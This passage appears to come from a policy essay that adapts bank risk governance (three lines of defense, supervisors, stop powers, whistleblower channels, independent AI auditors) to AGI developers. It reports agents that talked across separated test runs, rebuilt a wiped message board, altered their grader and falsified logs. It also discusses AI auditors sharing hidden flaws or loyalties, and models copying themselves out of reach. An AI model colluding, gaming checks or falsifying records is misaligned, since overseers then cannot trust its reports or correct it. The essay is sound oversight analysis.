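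A developer can still set limits on things it can count. If each of the 5,000 copies does ten tasks a day and logs are disabled in four of every 1,000 tasks, that is 200 disabled logs a day, even though the rate may sound tolerable. With a limit of ten a day, the CRO could point to a breach instead of relying on a feeling. The limit would not measure how much harm a disabled log could do.

Much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of a developer, but it shows the scale of loss a CRO might have to consider.

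Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can gain $10 billion from a deployment that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. An accident would wipe out the company. Its owners can still expect to gain $4.9 billion (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500). Even if the victims receive the company's whole $500 billion, everyone else can expect to lose $15 billion (0.01 × 1,500). A CRO who served only the shareholders should approve the deployment, so her written duties would have to cover harm to outsiders.

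Banks have a similar problem with deposit insurance, but a government can repay depositors after a bank fails. It could not undo a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. Much of the third line's value at a bank comes from learning after a loss, and an AGI developer may not get the chance to apply what it learns.

There are also few people outside the companies who could check their work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that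 outside experts find things insiders miss, though they may, like a bank's risk staff, hope for a job with the people they check.

Banks' largest advantage over AGI developers is supervision. Amodei has said that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that this plan leaves out three features of bank supervision. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no leading developer has described who outside the company can stop anything. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal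 deployment.

Strong legal powers do not guarantee effective supervision. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe. Weak legal powers can also be strengthened later. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine them and expel those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think AI developers could likewise start with a contract and leave the law until later.

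Their paper also measures the time needed for checks, which the bank model mostly takes for granted. They call unfinished checks "review debt". If a developer finishes a model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each one, after two years it will have built six models and reviewed four. They don't claim that a review must be faster than training, or that a long review proves a model safe. They want developers to publish how long training and review take, along with a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step.

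### One project with no rivals

The CRO of a single dominant project could ask for two more months of tests without handing the lead to a less careful company. Forethought accepts that centralizing development could reduce racing, allow more spending on safety work and make the weights harder to steal. The pressure to move quickly would return if the project's leaders thought a foreign rival was catching up.

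In other respects the three lines would be weaker. The project's directors would have no competitor to compare it with. A risk officer who lost her job could not move to another company at the frontier, so the threat of dismissal would frighten her more. Outside auditors would have much less capable AI systems than the project they were auditing. Every government department that bought AI would depend on one supplier, so they would all share any hidden flaw in its systems.

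Hastings-Woodhouse proposes outside checks on such a project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid a training run or an internal deployment. She would model its appointments on those of the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas she wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding. The project would also have an internal auditor (perhaps a special inspector general) and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

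This is stronger than anything in the bank rules, because the people who run the project could not dismiss the board. But she would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly so that it doesn't gather too much power. A perfectly reliable AI model that obeyed one politician might pass such a review. Forethought therefore wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee how a central project uses its AI. Without any of them, whoever ran the project would have the final say on appeals, and all three lines of defense would work for that person.

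### AI systems in all three lines

Developers already use AI to write code and test models, and could also use it for risk analysis and auditing. An AI auditor could read every transcript instead of a sample, and would have no career to protect. If each of the three lines independently missed a dangerous fault with probability 0.1, all three would miss it with probability 0.001.

Copies of one model would not be independent. Suppose that 5 percent of the time, a shared flaw blinds all three lines, and that otherwise they work as before. The chance that all three miss the fault is then

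0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051,

about 51 times as high. Better copies would hardly help. If each line missed only 1 percent of faults in the absence of the shared flaw, the total would still be 0.050. A fourth line using the same model would also leave it at 0.050.

The 5 percent is an assumption. Forethought points out that AI systems conducting an audit might have the same secret loyalty as the systems they audit, which is a reason to expect some such flaw, but it has not measured how often AI systems share errors. Human lines also share blind spots, as Credit Suisse's did, so 0.001 would be too optimistic for people too. But people in three departments have different histories, unlike three copies of a model.

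The lines of defense might even collude. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel found that OpenAI's agents had communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. They also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. If a developer's first line and its auditors were both agents like these, the audit records might be worthless.

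A company could estimate the shared flaw by planting 200 faults and counting how many got past all three lines. It should expect 0.2 to get through if the lines were independent and about ten if they shared the flaw. The test would be reassuring only if the planted faults resembled real ones and the AI systems could not tell they were being tested.

### Removing an objector only with outside consent

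The CRO in the example can lose her job if the chief executive persuades the board. A developer could agree not to dismiss its CRO or head of audit, or cut their pay or budget, without the consent of a body outside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar protection for an outside supervisor who works inside the company. All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, and no developer could dismiss the supervisor assigned to it.

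The main drawback of requiring an outside body to approve the risk officer's dismissal is that a company might be stuck with a bad officer for months. The outside body would need a quick way to approve a dismissal for incompetence, and the chief executive could try to use that process against a competent officer who annoyed him. He could also press the officer to resign, or fill the outside body with his friends. The rule would make no difference if the officer agreed with him.

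### A stop that holds until someone lifts it

While the directors waited to meet, the model kept running. Under a binding stop, the deployment could not start until the board had rejected the CRO's objection in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the supervisor they propose the power to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A developer should also include giving a model access to its successor's code.

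Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would let any employee trigger a pause, just as any worker can stop a Toyota production line. A pause of more than an hour would need approval from someone senior, and training could resume only after the board had heard a safety case. Requiring approval after an hour limits the damage from sabotage and false alarms. If each of 1,000 employees had a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping work each year, the company would have about ten false alarms a year. It would lose about ten hours of work if each pause lasted an hour, or ten weeks if each lasted a week.

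The one-hour limit also means that a junior employee's stop would lapse if her bosses disagreed with her. A reasonable compromise would let an employee's stop last until the CRO had examined the evidence, and the CRO's own stop last until the board lifted it. Even this could fail if the company defined the list of actions so narrowly that the stop never applied, if the directors lifted every stop within a day, or if the model had already copied itself somewhere the company could not reach.

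### Direct access to raw evidence

Risk staff who read only a summary would not have noticed the fourth run. Amodei has conceded this general problem, writing of Anthropic's long public reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Forethought wants auditors looking for secret loyalties to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced both, and that code's full change history.

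Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of leaks by giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a sealed environment, and limiting how long they can stay and how much they can retrieve. These limits protect secrets, but they also give the company excuses for delay. Access also doesn't help auditors if the evidence is false, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate monitoring system, never the agent itself, to log what an agent did.

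### A channel to an outside authority

If the chief executive and the board are the problem, the CRO needs someone outside the company to tell. The law could give her, the head of audit and ordinary employees a protected right to go straight to a public authority, and require them to do so when the company overrides a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a representative speak for worried employees so that they can stay anonymous. For emergencies, she points to a US intelligence system called CRITIC. In its first year, it cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

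Some warnings would be wrong, and some would reveal secrets. The authority that receives a warning also has to act, as the SEC failed to do over Lehman. The official who receives it might even want the dangerous system for himself. Since Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters, the warning channel should reach more than one branch of government, including legislators from more than one party. That would sacrifice more secrecy, but it would make it harder for one person to suppress a warning.

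### Separately built AI tools for audit

Auditors who use the developer's own model inherit its flaws. They could catch more of the faults that the first two lines miss by using a model that another company had built from different data, even if it was less capable. Suppose this model missed 30 percent of faults but didn't share the flaw that blinded the first two lines. The first two lines would both miss a fault with probability 0.0595, and the auditors would miss 30 percent of those faults, so the chance that all three lines missed a fault would fall from 0.051 to about 0.018.

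The developer would have to pay for a second system, possibly from a competitor, and give it access to valuable secrets. It could run the system on its own isolated computers so that nothing went back to the seller. The benefit would shrink if both companies had trained their models on much the same text, or on each other's output. If one project were far ahead, its model might be able to hide things no outside tool could find. The auditors would then depend more on controls that don't require a capable AI, such as stored fingerprints of the weights and a rule that two people approve every change.
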